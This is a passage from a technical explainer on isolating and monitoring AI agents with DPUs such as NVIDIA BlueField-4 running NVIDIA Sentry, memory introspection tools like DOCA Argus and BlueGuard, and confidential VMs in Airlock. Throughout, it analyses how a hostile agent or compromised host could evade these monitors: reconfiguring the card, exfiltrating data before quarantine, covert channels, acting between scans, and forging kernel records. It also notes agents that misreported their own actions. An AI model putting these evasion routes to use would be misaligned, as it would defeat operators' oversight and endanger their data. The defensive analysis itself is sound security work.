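The card also starts up independently of the host's operating system. If it has secure boot, fixed code in the chip checks the signature of the first firmware, which checks the next stage, and so on up to the card's operating system. The installation in NVIDIA's guide includes boot firmware, an Ubuntu 24.04 system and firmware for the network circuits. Administrators manage all this through a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a separate small processor on the card with its own network connection, which lets them install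 software on the card without going through the host.

### Device emulation and security monitoring

Cloud companies began moving work to such cards long before they needed to confine AI agents. AWS introduced its Nitro System in 2017. Until then, like most cloud companies, it had emulated virtual disks and network cards in software on the host. Nitro cards present these devices directly to the virtual machine. When a guest writes to its disk, the card reads the request from the queue and sends the data to AWS's storage service. A controller on one of the cards manages the server, and the host runs only a small KVM-based hypervisor that divides up processors and memory. Firecracker still emulates its devices in a process on the host.

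This change removes host code that a hostile guest could attack, although the card must now handle the guest's malformed requests safely. Nitro cards check whether a virtual machine is allowed to use a particular disk or network, but they do not detect whether the program inside is stealing data from a disk it is allowed to use.

In the newer designs, software on the card makes such judgements. This removes the host from the trusted computing base of the checks that the card can perform alone, but does not necessarily make the host harder to break into. BlueField can run this software and can also present network storage to the host as a local device.

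Like NVIDIA, Marvell is building such designs. *Agentic AI at Scale*, a white paper Marvell wrote with Red Hat and F5, describes running a proxy called NGINX Plus on Marvell's OCTEON DPU to protect servers that offer tools to agents. The proxy decrypts each incoming connection and checks the caller's token before the request reaches the server.

### What operators gain

The main benefit is that the security monitor can keep working after an attacker compromises the host. NVIDIA says BlueField continues to monitor, enforce policy and record events in that case. For network rules, this works because the card sits between the host and the network. An attacker at level 3 can make the host send any packet, but if the card allows connections only to the model and a package server, it blocks packets to any other address.

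Moving the monitor also frees processor time on the host. Slides from Netdev, a conference on Linux networking, note that encryption and login checks take time from the servers running agents' tools. In a press release of 21 October 2026, NVIDIA claims that its agent-monitoring software, running on BlueField-4, lets a system support up to 20% more agents. A full 20% gain would mean that the work moved to the card had been taking about a sixth of the host's capacity. An operator that previously ran little security software on its hosts would gain much less, and the card itself costs money and uses electricity.

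DPUs are especially useful on *bare-metal* servers, which run a customer's operating system directly on the hardware. On a virtualized server, the provider can place a monitor in the hypervisor, below the customer's kernel, but a bare-metal server has no such layer because the customer's kernel controls the whole main processor. A DPU gives the provider a separate processor that it controls, where the monitor can run. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 guide covers this case and treats the host as untrusted.

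### Keeping the host from reconfiguring the card

A DPU does not provide this protection automatically. BlueField cards can operate in several modes, some of which give the host much more control over the card than others.

| Mode | The card's own processor | What an administrator on the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Takes no part in handling traffic | Control the card like an ordinary network card |
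| DPU mode | Controls the network traffic | Still reach the card's management functions |
| Zero-trust mode | Controls the network traffic | Use the card as a network card, but not manage it |

DPU mode is convenient because a server's administrator can install and repair the card's software from the host. But an attacker who has compromised the host has the same rights, and could install a different operating system on the card or switch it to NIC mode so that packets no longer pass through the security monitor. Either change would take the attacker from level 3 to level 4 without exploiting any flaw in the card.

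Zero-trust mode closes this route. In NVIDIA's guide, the line `dpuMode: zero-trust` selects it. The card then looks like a standard network card to the host, and administrators can manage it only through the BMC on a separate network. An operator that leaves its cards in DPU mode still saves processor time but should not count on the monitor surviving a hostile host.

### The parts of NVIDIA Sentry

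NVIDIA Sentry applies this arrangement to AI agents. NVIDIA announced it on 28 September 2026 and described it in more detail on 21 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it is an optional hardware layer of NVIDIA's agent safety platform, in which OpenShell provides the software controls. The agents run on the server's main processors, which NVIDIA calls Vera, and Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 card in the same server.

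*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the card sits on the server's only path to the language model. An agent needs a reply from its model before each new step, so whoever controls this path can observe the whole loop and interrupt it. The requests also contain the results of earlier commands, which makes them a better record of the agent's work than the agent's own account. NVIDIA's September announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) mentions that some agents in recent incidents misreported what they had done.

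DOCA Tower, a proxy based on the widely used open-source proxy Envoy, inspects this traffic. It is part of DOCA, NVIDIA's collection of software for BlueField cards. According to the page's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, DOCA Tower decrypts requests, checks them against rules and can have AI models classify them. A second component, DOCA Argus, reads parts of the host's memory to find out which programs are running. The card's switching circuits can then enforce a decision by dropping packets.

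If the card cuts an agent off from the model, the agent can't plan another step, but a script it has already started can continue, and a malicious package doesn't need the model at all. The card therefore also has to restrict the server's other traffic, or that code could send data elsewhere after the agent has stopped.

### One request to a model

Suppose an agent has just run a test that failed, and its software asks the model for a fix. NVIDIA describes the components rather than this exact example, but the request would probably travel as follows:

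1. The agent's software puts the conversation so far and the test's output into a request. OpenShell's supervisor checks it as described earlier and sends it on over an encrypted connection.
2. The packets reach BlueField-4, which directs them to DOCA Tower on the card's own cores. DOCA Tower is a *transparent* proxy, meaning that programs on the host don't have to choose to use it. An attacker on the host has no proxy setting to turn off.
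3. DOCA Tower answers in the model's place, using a certificate that the supervisor trusts, and decrypts the request.
4. DOCA Tower submits facts about the request to Open Policy Agent, a general rule engine that is unrelated to AI agents despite its name. A rule might allow a request only if it is for an approved model and comes from a container with an approved cryptographic fingerprint. DOCA Argus would supply the fingerprint.
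5. If the operator has added a classifier, it either examines the request while DOCA Tower holds it or examines a copy after DOCA Tower has sent it on.
6. DOCA Tower opens its own encrypted connection to the model and forwards the request.
7. The reply returns through DOCA Tower. It may contain the next command for the agent to run, so a rule at this point could stop a harmful command before it starts.

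The last step gives DOCA Tower an advantage over a monitor that checks only what the agent does. But models usually send replies a few words at a time, so DOCA Tower would have to hold back any command until all of it had arrived. The beginning of a command often doesn't show what the whole command will do.

NVIDIA describes the monitor as beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge", but whether the agent can detect it depends on the set-up. A program that connects directly can tell from the certificate it receives that a proxy answered instead of the model. Behind OpenShell, the program would see the supervisor's certificate and could not easily tell whether there was a second proxy.

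Decrypting traffic takes far more work than filtering it by address. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* reports that Envoy, running on a single BlueField-3 core with 5 MB messages, handled 6.6 Gb/s with ordinary encryption software and 13.6 Gb/s with the card's encryption circuits. At the higher rate, filling BlueField-3's 400 Gb/s link would take about 30 cores, but the card has 16. BlueField-4 is more powerful, but NVIDIA's 800 Gb/s figure for it doesn't measure how fast a proxy can decrypt and inspect requests.

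Requests to language models may not need anything close to that speed. NVIDIA (2026) says in its October article on OpenShell that one rack of Vera processors can support more than 11,000 agent environments. If each sent 1 MB to its model every ten seconds, the rack would produce about 8.8 Gb/s, spread over many cards. Running a classifier on every request would probably take much more computing power than decrypting it. Inspecting the software packages agents download would also add a lot of traffic.

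### Telling one agent from another

BlueField-4 can block a single agent only if it can identify that agent's packets. The host normally helps by giving each sandbox its own virtual network card, which BlueField treats as a separate source, or by sending several sandboxes' traffic through one connection with a different address for each.

Once an attacker controls the host, this information is unreliable. The host's kernel can send packets through any virtual card that belongs to the host, so one agent's data could appear to come from another agent. BlueField-4 could still enforce any rule that applies to every agent on the server. But to be sure of stopping a particular agent, the operator might have to cut off the whole server and interrupt every other agent on it.

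NVIDIA's press release also says that NVIDIA Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent that tries to leave its boundary. The card can enforce a network quarantine by itself. But ending a process normally requires the host's kernel, which an attacker at level 3 controls, so the agent's code could keep running inside the quarantined server and destroy files there, though it could no longer send them out.

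### Blocking a request or reacting to it

A security monitor can check traffic *inline*, holding each request until the check is complete, or it can let traffic through and quarantine the agent if it detects a problem. NVIDIA Sentry can do both, and NVIDIA says quarantine takes milliseconds.

A workload on a fast network can send a lot of data in a few milliseconds. If it sends at 10 Gbit/s and the card cuts it off after 5 milliseconds, 6.25 MB have already left. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, so it fits in a single packet, and a full-sized packet takes 1.2 microseconds to send at this speed.

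The amount that escapes is the sending speed multiplied by the reaction time:

| Time until the card blocks the traffic | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 6.25 KB | 625 KB | 6.25 MB |
| 100 milliseconds | 125 KB | 12.5 MB | 125 MB |
| 1 second | 1.25 MB | 125 MB | 1.25 GB |

Limiting the workload's network speed helps protect large files but not keys. To keep a 32-byte key from leaving within 5 milliseconds, the operator would have to limit the connection to about 51 kbit/s, roughly dial-up speed, which would make most agents useless.

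Quarantine is much more valuable against bulk theft. Copying a 1 TB database at 10 Gbit/s takes more than 13 minutes, so a reaction within 5 milliseconds would protect nearly all of it, and even a reaction after ten seconds would protect almost 99%. Quarantine can also stop an agent from attacking the next server in a long series. But reaction times in the table start from the first byte. If a classifier needs several requests to recognize the theft, that delay may matter far more than how fast the card can drop packets.

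Inline checking can block data before the first byte gets through, but it delays every request. For Maiti's healthcare agents, an extra 50-millisecond check would lengthen the wait for each model reply by 2% to 10%. Most users would accept this, but they might be less patient with a classifier that often blocked harmless work. Operators may therefore prefer to use less reliable classifiers only to raise alarms.

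With inline checking, the operator must also decide whether a proxy crash should stop all traffic or let it pass without inspection. OpenShell stops it. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 guide similarly gives one of the card's two software switches a `secure` setting, under which the switch does not start forwarding packets by default if it loses contact with its controller. Stopping traffic protects the boundary, but it also lets one broken component halt every agent on the server.

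An agent that handles credentials is safest with a short list of allowed destinations, inline checks on everything sent to them, and quarantine for suspicious patterns that only become visible over time. Keeping the real credentials out of the sandbox, as OpenShell does, protects them better than these measures do.

### Traffic that never crosses the card

A DPU can filter only the traffic that passes through it. Two sandboxes on the same server may be able to communicate through the host's network software or a shared file without sending anything through the card. A covert channel between programs on the same processor also bypasses it. If the agents in the Hugging Face attack had all been on one server with an unfiltered local connection, a DPU might have missed much of what they sent each other.

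Some traffic leaves the server without going through BlueField-4. WWT, a company that installs data-centre equipment, says one of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin compute trays contains two Vera processors, four GPUs, one BlueField-4 and four ConnectX-9 network cards. The ConnectX-9 cards carry this traffic, connecting the GPUs to those in other trays. So even if NVIDIA Sentry is on the only path to the model, other traffic can leave the server without passing through it.

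According to NVIDIA, its BlueField Astra system extends the DPU's control to this second network between GPU servers and keeps that control away from customers' workloads. An operator that relies on NVIDIA Sentry would have to check that Astra or some other control covers the ConnectX-9 cards, or run agents on servers that don't have them.

NVIDIA's DOCA Vault lets BlueField approve or refuse each attempt to open, read or write a file in network storage. It uses information from DOCA Argus to identify the program making the request. This could prevent an agent from reading a customer database, which is better than trying to recognize the data as it leaves.

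Lockwood, who helped create another company's design for policy enforcement on BlueField-4, points out that DOCA Vault works only with files. It does not support S3, a common interface for storing and retrieving data over the web, so an agent that uses S3 would need a different control. However, the storage company MinIO has said it will use DOCA Vault to secure S3 traffic. DOCA Vault also depends on virtio-fs, the file-sharing system that gave Kata guests more ways to attack the host. On BlueField, software on the card interprets the file requests, so a bug in that software could expose the card.

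### Content the card cannot read

DOCA Tower has the same difficulty as OpenShell's supervisor with programs that accept only one particular certificate. The operator has to block these programs or filter their traffic by address and port alone.

A workload can also encrypt a secret before putting it in a request. DOCA Tower would remove the outer encryption and be left with unreadable bytes, which might be stolen data or an ordinary compressed file. The operator could block unfamiliar content, but agents often send images, archives and program files for good reasons. A classifier might flag the request as unusual but be unable to identify its contents.

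The rules may also be wrong, and running them on separate hardware makes them harder to change but does not correct them. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* similarly says that the result depends on how the operator configures the policies and on whether the system recognizes harmful behaviour.

Using both OpenShell and NVIDIA Sentry should catch some mistakes that either would miss alone. They run on separate processors but are not fully independent, because NVIDIA makes both. If an operator copies the same list of allowed destinations into both, an error in the list will pass both checks.

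### How hostile code could reach the monitor

An attacker may be able to skip some of the four levels of compromise. DOCA Tower reads requests whose content a compromised workload controls. If Envoy or one of the classifiers mishandled that content, the workload might take over the security monitor (level 4) without first compromising a kernel or the host. Envoy is written in C++, which lacks the protections against memory errors that Go and Rust have. Operators can reduce this risk by running the proxy on the card with few privileges.

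An attacker who succeeded would find a lot of valuable information in one place. A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every prompt, reply and credential that passes through it, and it holds a key that lets it impersonate the services agents contact. Each OpenShell supervisor handles one sandbox's secrets, but one card could handle those of every agent on the server. DOCA Tower could reduce what an attacker can steal by not decrypting connections that don't need inspection.

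A compromised card may also be able to harm the host. BlueField uses direct memory access, and DOCA Argus depends on reading the host kernel's memory. If the host's input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) also lets the card write to that memory, an attacker on the card could alter the kernel. Operators therefore have to protect the card at least as well as the host.

Attacking the card's management interface may be easier than attacking the proxy. CVE-2025-23256, which NVIDIA disclosed in 2025, was an authorization error in BlueField's management interface that let an attacker with local access change the card's configuration. Such a flaw is particularly serious for a security monitor because the monitor's separation from the host depends on that configuration.

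In the setup described in NVIDIA's guide to zero-trust mode, the operator also has to trust other machines. The system requires the same administrator password on the BMC of every card it manages, and stores that password in a settings file. Anyone who read the file and could reach the management network might be able to replace the software on all the cards. The guide does tell operators to change the BMC's default password, and the setup puts the management network behind a firewall.

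In the guide's example, the firewall, the administrators' login machine and the three machines that run the Kubernetes control software are all virtual machines on one physical server. This is reasonable for a demonstration with a single worker server. In a large data centre, an attacker who took over that physical server could bypass the separation between each host and its card. The operator would do better to run these functions on separate physical servers and give each card its own password where the management software allows it.

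The DPU still adds protection, because an agent that has broken out of its sandbox has to find a second flaw or a stolen password to reach the card, whereas a monitor on the host would already be compromised. The advantage is greatest when the card does little and has few ways in. For example, a plain list of allowed addresses is much easier to protect than a proxy that decrypts every message and passes it to several AI models.

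### Evidence so far

NVIDIA claims that NVIDIA Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds and increase capacity by 20%. The press release gives no baseline with the capacity figure and no exact reaction time. It also doesn't specify whether the reaction time is measured from the agent's first forbidden action or from when Sentry recognizes that action, which could greatly affect how much data escapes.

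Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether NVIDIA Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted actions, and notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. Outside testers could give attackers full control of a host and check whether they can reach the card or get data past it. The testers would also need to count how often the monitor blocks harmless requests, since operators tend to relax a monitor that keeps interrupting useful work.

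NVIDIA Sentry's availability is less clear than OpenShell's. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that NVIDIA describes the overall architecture as available now. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the September launch lists OpenShell, but not NVIDIA Sentry, among the software that developers could already download. NVIDIA Sentry also requires servers with BlueField-4 cards, so many operators who can use OpenShell today can't yet add NVIDIA Sentry.

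## Reading host memory from a DPU

A packet's destination address shows where data is going, but not which program sent it or what else that program has been doing. A DPU can look for this information in the host's memory, where the kernel keeps a record of every process, open file and network connection. The card copies parts of that memory by direct memory access (DMA) over PCIe, the link between the card and the host's processor, and software on the card interprets the bytes. Researchers call this *memory introspection*. It doesn't need a monitoring program on the host, which an attacker there could turn off.

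Checking a host's memory from a separate processor is an older idea than DPUs. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) describes an early system, Copilot, that used a separate processor to compute hashes (short fingerprints) of kernel memory that should never change, and reported any difference to a second computer. Cloud companies do something similar from the hypervisor, which can read the memory of its virtual machines. *Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) objects that a hypervisor adds a large amount of trusted software, and that a bare-metal server doesn't have one. Its system has the hardware read the memory instead. An operator uses a special language to describe what to look for, and a compiler turns the description into hardware operations.

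### From raw bytes to a list of processes

A DMA read returns the bytes at a physical address, with no sign of whether they belong to a photograph, a password or the kernel's record of a process. The distance between the bytes and their meaning to the operating system is the *semantic gap*. To list the processes on a Linux host, a monitor on the card has to close that gap in four steps:

1. **Find the kernel.** The monitor identifies the exact kernel version and loads a matching memory map, which gives the position of important data and the layout of each record. Linux usually loads its kernel at a random address, so the monitor also has to work out how far everything has moved.
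2. **Translate addresses.** Kernel records refer to each other by virtual address, but the card needs physical ones. The monitor reads the kernel's page tables and does in software what the processor does in hardware. For much of the kernel's memory, the two addresses differ by a fixed amount, so one subtraction is enough.
3. **Read the structures.** Linux keeps a record called a `task_struct` for each process. The monitor starts at `init_task`, whose position is in the map, and follows the pointer in each record to the next until it returns to the start. Other pointers lead to the process's open files and memory.
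4. **Compare with the expected state.** The monitor checks the results against a list of approved programs, an earlier scan or a set of rules.

A small error in the map can make the monitor read the wrong data. If one kernel build stores a process's name eight bytes further along than another, a monitor using the other build's map will read part of the name and part of something else.

NVIDIA's App Shield software gives a simple example of the fourth step. It hashes the memory pages that a chosen program and its libraries cannot write to, then rechecks the loaded pages at regular intervals. This can reveal changes to a running program's code. It is less useful for an agent's scripts, because the Python interpreter's code has the same hash whether the script it runs is harmless or malicious.

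### BlueGuard

*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2025) describes a system built to read the memory of both a host and its virtual machines from a BlueField-2 card. Eight of the nine researchers worked at NVIDIA, which makes the card.

The BlueGuard paper says that some existing tools compete with the virtual machines for the host's processor and others perform poorly. Those tools also can't inspect a hypervisor or a bare-metal server. Because the DPU is physically separate from the host, BlueGuard can inspect both without taking processor time from the workloads.

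Reading host memory quickly is difficult because the monitor often can't request the next record until the current one arrives. If each read took 2 microseconds, following a list of 1,000 processes would take at least 2 milliseconds. Doing this for 30 virtual machines in turn would take at least 60 milliseconds.

BlueGuard reduces the delay by letting its programs bypass the card's operating system kernel when they access memory. The programs can also switch to another task with little overhead while a read is in progress. In the example, the card could follow all 30 lists at once, so most of the waiting would overlap. Orenbach and colleagues report delays on the scale of microseconds.

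The paper also introduces *delta introspection*, which detects changes faster. Most processes on a server are the same from one scan to the next, so a monitor that focuses on the differences has much less to decode.

In tests, BlueGuard detected changes or threats 4.3 times as fast as earlier work and monitored tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host. The card could also isolate an infected machine from the network, whereas Copilot could only raise an alarm because its DMA reads gave it no way to intervene.

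The speed-up would cut detection time from 43 milliseconds to 10, which could save a lot of data during a bulk theft. But detection time does not measure what share of attacks the system catches.

Monitoring tens of virtual machines may be enough for a server that rents out large ones, but AWS can fit thousands of small Firecracker microVMs on one machine. Ordinary containers are easier to cover because they share a kernel, so one process list includes them all. gVisor is harder to cover. The host's records include gVisor's own processes, but the workload's process table is in the gVisor Sentry's memory, in a form that a map of the Linux kernel doesn't describe.

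### What DOCA Argus reports

DOCA Argus is NVIDIA's commercial version of this idea and supplies NVIDIA Sentry with information about running programs. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus identifies the host's Linux version, applies a memory map and reads selected regions by DMA. It supports x86 and Arm processors, and each card monitors the server it is attached to.

Argus can report processes and threads, the files they use, their network connections, and the SHA-256 hashes of programs and libraries. It also identifies the container, pod, virtual machine and GPU associated with a process, so an investigator can trace a suspicious connection to one agent's container.

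A policy engine discards irrelevant activity and turns the rest into events, which describe what happened, or alerts, which call for a response. These are some of the messages:

| Activity | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A program ran a command in the Bash shell | Event | Information |
| A program cleared or disabled Bash's history | Alert | High |
| A container started or stopped | Event | Information |
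| A program opened or closed a file | Event | Information |
| A program closed a file that it had permission to change | Alert | Medium |

The last alert means only that the file might have changed. A coding agent saves files all day, so an operator would have to filter these alerts or would soon stop reading them. The shell messages cover only Bash, so a workload that starts programs directly from Python would not produce them. Argus could still report the processes.

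NVIDIA expects containers started from the same image to behave alike, so Argus can compare each one with a profile of normal behaviour. This works better for a web server than for an agent, which writes new programs for each task. In the sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, nearly a third of agents imported new packages after their first turn. A strict profile would raise many false alarms, and loosening it to avoid them would let almost anything the agent ran count as normal.

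NVIDIA says on its software catalogue page that Argus protects privacy because it takes information only from kernel structures. That is hard to reconcile with the command-line arguments in Argus's reports, since Linux keeps those in the program's own memory. People and agents sometimes put passwords in these arguments, so operators should treat Argus's logs as confidential.

### Installing Argus

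Argus needs a BlueField-3 or newer card. NVIDIA's service guide specifies DPU mode, but its deployment guides use zero-trust mode, which is safer against a hostile host.

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 deployment guide, first published in September 2025, gives instructions for installing Argus as a container on the card, then has an administrator change the host's start-up settings and reboot the host. The new settings put the host's IOMMU, which normally limits a device's access to memory, into passthrough mode. The card can then read all of the host's memory instead of only the buffers its driver has set aside. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) extends the example to two servers and also requires the IOMMU to be turned on in the server's firmware settings. Both guides nevertheless describe Argus as needing no configuration.

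Passthrough normally lets a device write to memory as well as read it, so a compromised card could alter the host's kernel. The Argus container also runs in privileged mode on the card, where it interprets data that hostile programs may have influenced. A flaw in that code could take an attacker straight to level 4, control of the processor that runs the monitor.

Several other settings affect what Argus can find:

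- The operator chooses the delay between scans, in minutes, seconds or milliseconds.
- Limits apply to the number of processes, threads, open files and kernel modules that Argus reads, and to the length of text. If the limits are too low for a busy server, the reports will be incomplete.
- Argus normally generates its memory map automatically. If this fails, an administrator can create the map on the monitored server and copy it to the card. That is safest before any untrusted code has run there, since a false map would mislead every later scan.
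- Argus doesn't send its records to another machine by default. Unless the operator turns this on, an attacker who reaches level 4 could delete them.

NVIDIA has tested Argus only with KVM-based hypervisors. Argus works with Kata Containers only if the operator has enabled Kata's support for NVIDIA DPUs.

In the September 2025 guide, the administrator checks the installation by running `sleep 100`, which does nothing for 100 seconds. Argus recorded the new process and its command line, followed by the program file and two system libraries with their hashes. It labelled all three files "foreign", although they are standard parts of Ubuntu, so a useful installation also needs a list of approved files.

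The command prompt in the same test shows the administrator logging in to the card from the monitored server. Operators shouldn't copy this step, because if the server can reach the card's management network, an attacker who controls the server can try to log in too.

### What "1,000 times faster" and "zero overhead" mean

NVIDIA claims that its DOCA software detects threats "up to 1,000x faster than software-only agentless approaches". An *agentless* tool examines a server without a monitoring program installed on it. NVIDIA names no competing product and publishes no measurement with the claim, and agentless tools vary widely in speed. Being 1,000 times faster would mean a result every 86 seconds if the comparison is with a daily scan, or every millisecond if it is with a one-second scan.

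Orenbach and colleagues measured their 4.3-fold improvement against earlier work on an older card. The smaller figure is consistent with theirs and is better evidence of what a DPU adds to introspection.

NVIDIA also describes Argus as having a "zero-overhead design", which appears to mean that Argus uses none of the host's processor time. Elsewhere, NVIDIA claims only "minimal operational overhead". Liu and colleagues claim "zero CPU overhead" for their own system, which is more precise because the reads still use the host's memory and PCIe link.

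Scans should usually use little of the host's memory bandwidth. If a monitor read 10 KB for each of 1,000 processes, each scan would copy 10 MB. At 100 scans a second, the monitor would use 1 GB/s, while a modern server's memory can typically supply hundreds of GB/s.

### Events between scans

A monitor that scans memory can miss anything that begins and ends between two scans. If it scans every *T* seconds and the evidence of an event stays in memory for *d* seconds (*d* < *T*), a scan can catch the event only if it starts in the *d* seconds before that scan. For an event that starts at a random time, the chance of detection is therefore at most *d*/*T*.

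| Evidence lasts | Scan every 10 ms | Scan every 100 ms | Scan every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 ms | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 500 ms | 100% | 100% | 50% |

These are upper limits, because a scan can reach the right record and still misread it. NVIDIA's `sleep 100` test avoids the problem, since scanning at almost any reasonable interval would catch a process that lasts 100 seconds.

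A program can still send out a password in a millisecond, but the monitor is more likely to catch a program that acts repeatedly. If a program performed 100 independent 1-millisecond actions and the monitor scanned every 100 milliseconds, the monitor would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, though perhaps only after most of the damage was done.

Evidence of a program can stay in host memory much longer than the program runs, which gives the DPU more time to find it. A command may remain in the shell's history after it finishes, and a connection may stay in the kernel's tables. But tools often start Bash in a mode that normally keeps no history, so an operator can't rely on shell history to monitor agents.

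BlueGuard's design helps shorten *T* by making scans faster. Scanning at unpredictable times also helps, because a hostile program that knew the schedule could act between scans. The card's packet filter can block a forbidden connection even if no scan finds the program responsible.

### Memory that changes during the copy

The host keeps running while the DPU reads its memory. A process might end just after the monitor reads the pointer to its record, and the kernel might reuse that memory before the monitor reads the record. The monitor would then decode unrelated data as if it were a process record.

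Code inside the kernel takes a lock to keep other code from changing the data until it has finished. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* points out that a device using DMA can't take these locks. Software in a hypervisor can pause a virtual machine while it reads, which slows the workload, but a DPU has no comparable way to pause the host.

A monitor can read important records twice and accept them only if both copies match. It can also reject impossible values, such as a pointer to an address outside memory, and wait for another scan before raising an alarm. These checks remove many errors but add delay, and data can still change and change back between two reads. It is therefore risky to let the card quarantine a server automatically after a single strange reading.

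Some information isn't in ordinary memory. The processor holds the values it is working with in registers, one of which determines which page tables it uses. The card can't read that register, so it has to find the page tables through the kernel's records. The processor also keeps a small cache of recent address translations, which may differ for a while from the tables in memory. Data caches are less of a problem on typical servers, because the hardware gives a device the latest value even if that value hasn't yet reached main memory.

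### When the kernel's records are false

NVIDIA goes too far in calling host memory "the authoritative source of truth" and claiming that detection remains intact after an attacker compromises the operating system. Argus would keep running on the card, but an attacker at level 3 controls the kernel whose records it reads. Linux normally keeps those records accurate because it uses them to run programs. A compromised kernel could run a program that is missing from the process list or give it the name of an approved one. It could also change the IOMMU's settings to restrict what the card can read.

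Defenders can make such deception harder. Linux records the same process in several places, including the process list, its parent's list of children and the scheduler's queues, so a monitor can look for disagreements between them. It can hash the kernel's code and other data that should stay fixed, as Copilot did. It can raise an alarm if it suddenly loses access to memory. A DPU can also compare the connections listed in memory with the packets that cross the card, because traffic from an unlisted connection strongly suggests that something is hidden.

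An attacker who knew about these checks could try to keep all the false records consistent. That would take more work and leave more room for mistakes, but because it's possible, a clean scan doesn't prove that the host is clean. An alarm is more informative, provided the operator has ruled out an inconsistent read or an outdated memory map.

The reliability of the records depends on the level of compromise. At level 1, the attacker controls only a process in the sandbox, so the host's kernel still keeps accurate records and Argus can provide good evidence of what an agent ran. At level 2, the guest's kernel may give false information about programs inside the virtual machine, but the host's records of the VMM remain reliable. At level 3, the host's records become unreliable too.

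This affects the rules that DOCA Tower and DOCA Vault enforce, because both can rely on Argus to identify the program or container making a request. A hostile host could make one agent's requests appear to come from another, as it can with network packets. The operator can limit the harm by not giving any container access that would be dangerous if the other containers on the same server had it.

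A DPU cannot read the protected memory of a confidential virtual machine. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) instead inspects the virtual machine using a privileged program inside it, and *RealmEye* (2026) addresses the same need on Arm processors.

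## Putting the monitor in a second confidential virtual machine

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from its guest. A *confidential virtual machine* also protects the guest from the host, because the processor stops the host's operating system and VMM from reading or changing the guest's memory. Cloud customers use such machines to process private data on servers they don't own. Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft presented in November 2026, runs each agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another, so an attacker who controls the agent's kernel or the host should not be able to tamper with the supervisor.

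### How the processor protects a guest from its host

AMD, Intel and Arm each have their own design for confidential virtual machines. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) treats AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX as the two production-ready designs.

The first version of AMD's design, SEV, encrypted each virtual machine's memory with a separate key held by a security processor on the chip. SEV-ES also encrypted the guest's registers at each VM exit. But a hostile host could still tamper with memory it couldn't read, for example by replacing an encrypted page with an older copy. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records who may use each 4 KiB page. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) explain in *FABRICKED* that the hardware checks this table whenever anything on the system accesses main memory.

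Intel's TDX puts a trusted module between the host and its confidential guests. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) divides the system into four "worlds". The host runs in one, and confidential virtual machines run in another, called the Realm world. The processor checks which world each page belongs to and blocks the host from Realm pages. Root firmware switches the processor between worlds. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), which is firmware, not a security monitor, controls the guests' second-level page tables.

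In all three designs, the host still allocates memory and decides when each guest runs, so it can starve or stop a guest at any time.

*More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) puts CCA's root firmware at about 500,000 lines of code, the RMM at 33,000 and the guest operating system at 26 million or more. Most of the code a guest's owner has to trust is therefore in the guest itself.

### Attestation

A hostile host could start an ordinary virtual machine and pretend that it was a confidential one. *Attestation* lets a remote party check before sending any secrets. On CCA it works like this:

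1. While the host loads the guest, the RMM computes a hash of the guest's initial code, data and configuration.
2. The remote party sends the guest a fresh random number, and the guest passes it to the RMM.
3. The platform returns a signed token that contains the hash, the random number and any measurements added since the guest started.
4. The remote party checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and sends its secrets only if they match.

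The random number prevents the host from reusing an old token. The token shows what software the guest started with, but an attacker could take over that software a minute later. Attesting an agent's virtual machine is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do.

### Why one confidential machine is not enough

Putting the agent and its supervisor in one confidential virtual machine would keep the supervisor's credentials from the host. But an attacker who took over the guest's kernel (level 2) would control the supervisor too, because the processor protects the virtual machine as a whole and does not separate the programs inside it.

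Confidential Containers, an open-source project that builds on Kata Containers, has the same limitation. It runs each Kubernetes pod in a confidential virtual machine, and the pod's containers share that machine's kernel. Researchers have also tried to protect containers on Arm processors while trusting less code. *Shielded but Lightweight* argues that CCA can avoid the inefficiency of wrapping containers in virtual machines. According to *More Granular, Less Trust*, RContainer replaces the guest operating system in the trusted computing base with one of about 5,000 lines. These systems protect a container from its host, so they don't help an operator whose main worry is the code in the container.

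### Airlock's two machines

Airlock divides OpenShell between two virtual machines. The *workload VM* contains the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker. The *Airlock VM* contains the supervisor, the gateway and the real credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls both the workload VM's kernel and the host, and that the two cooperate.

The workload VM can reach files and the network only through a shared file system and a vsock connection, both based on virtio. Programs in the Airlock VM serve these devices, which a program on the host would normally do. They use a 32 MB region of memory that only the two VMs can access. *CAEC* (2025) introduced this kind of shared memory for CCA, and *Sharing is caring* (2026) added firmware rules that limit which VMs can communicate.

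Each machine gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other by its hash. The RMM checks that the two policies agree and that the hashes match its own measurements. It then gives both machines access to the shared region, removes any memory the workload VM shares with the host, and blocks further sharing between them. Nobody can change a policy after the RMM accepts it. The Airlock VM's attestation token covers these rules, so a remote party can check them.

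The machines also need a way to signal each other when a request or reply is waiting. Sending this signal through the host would be slow and reveal when the agent is active. Airlock adds a call to the RMM that delivers an interrupt directly from one machine to the other. If the receiving machine is not running, the interrupt waits until the host next runs that machine.

### One file write

Suppose the agent's script adds a line to `/work/notes.txt`:

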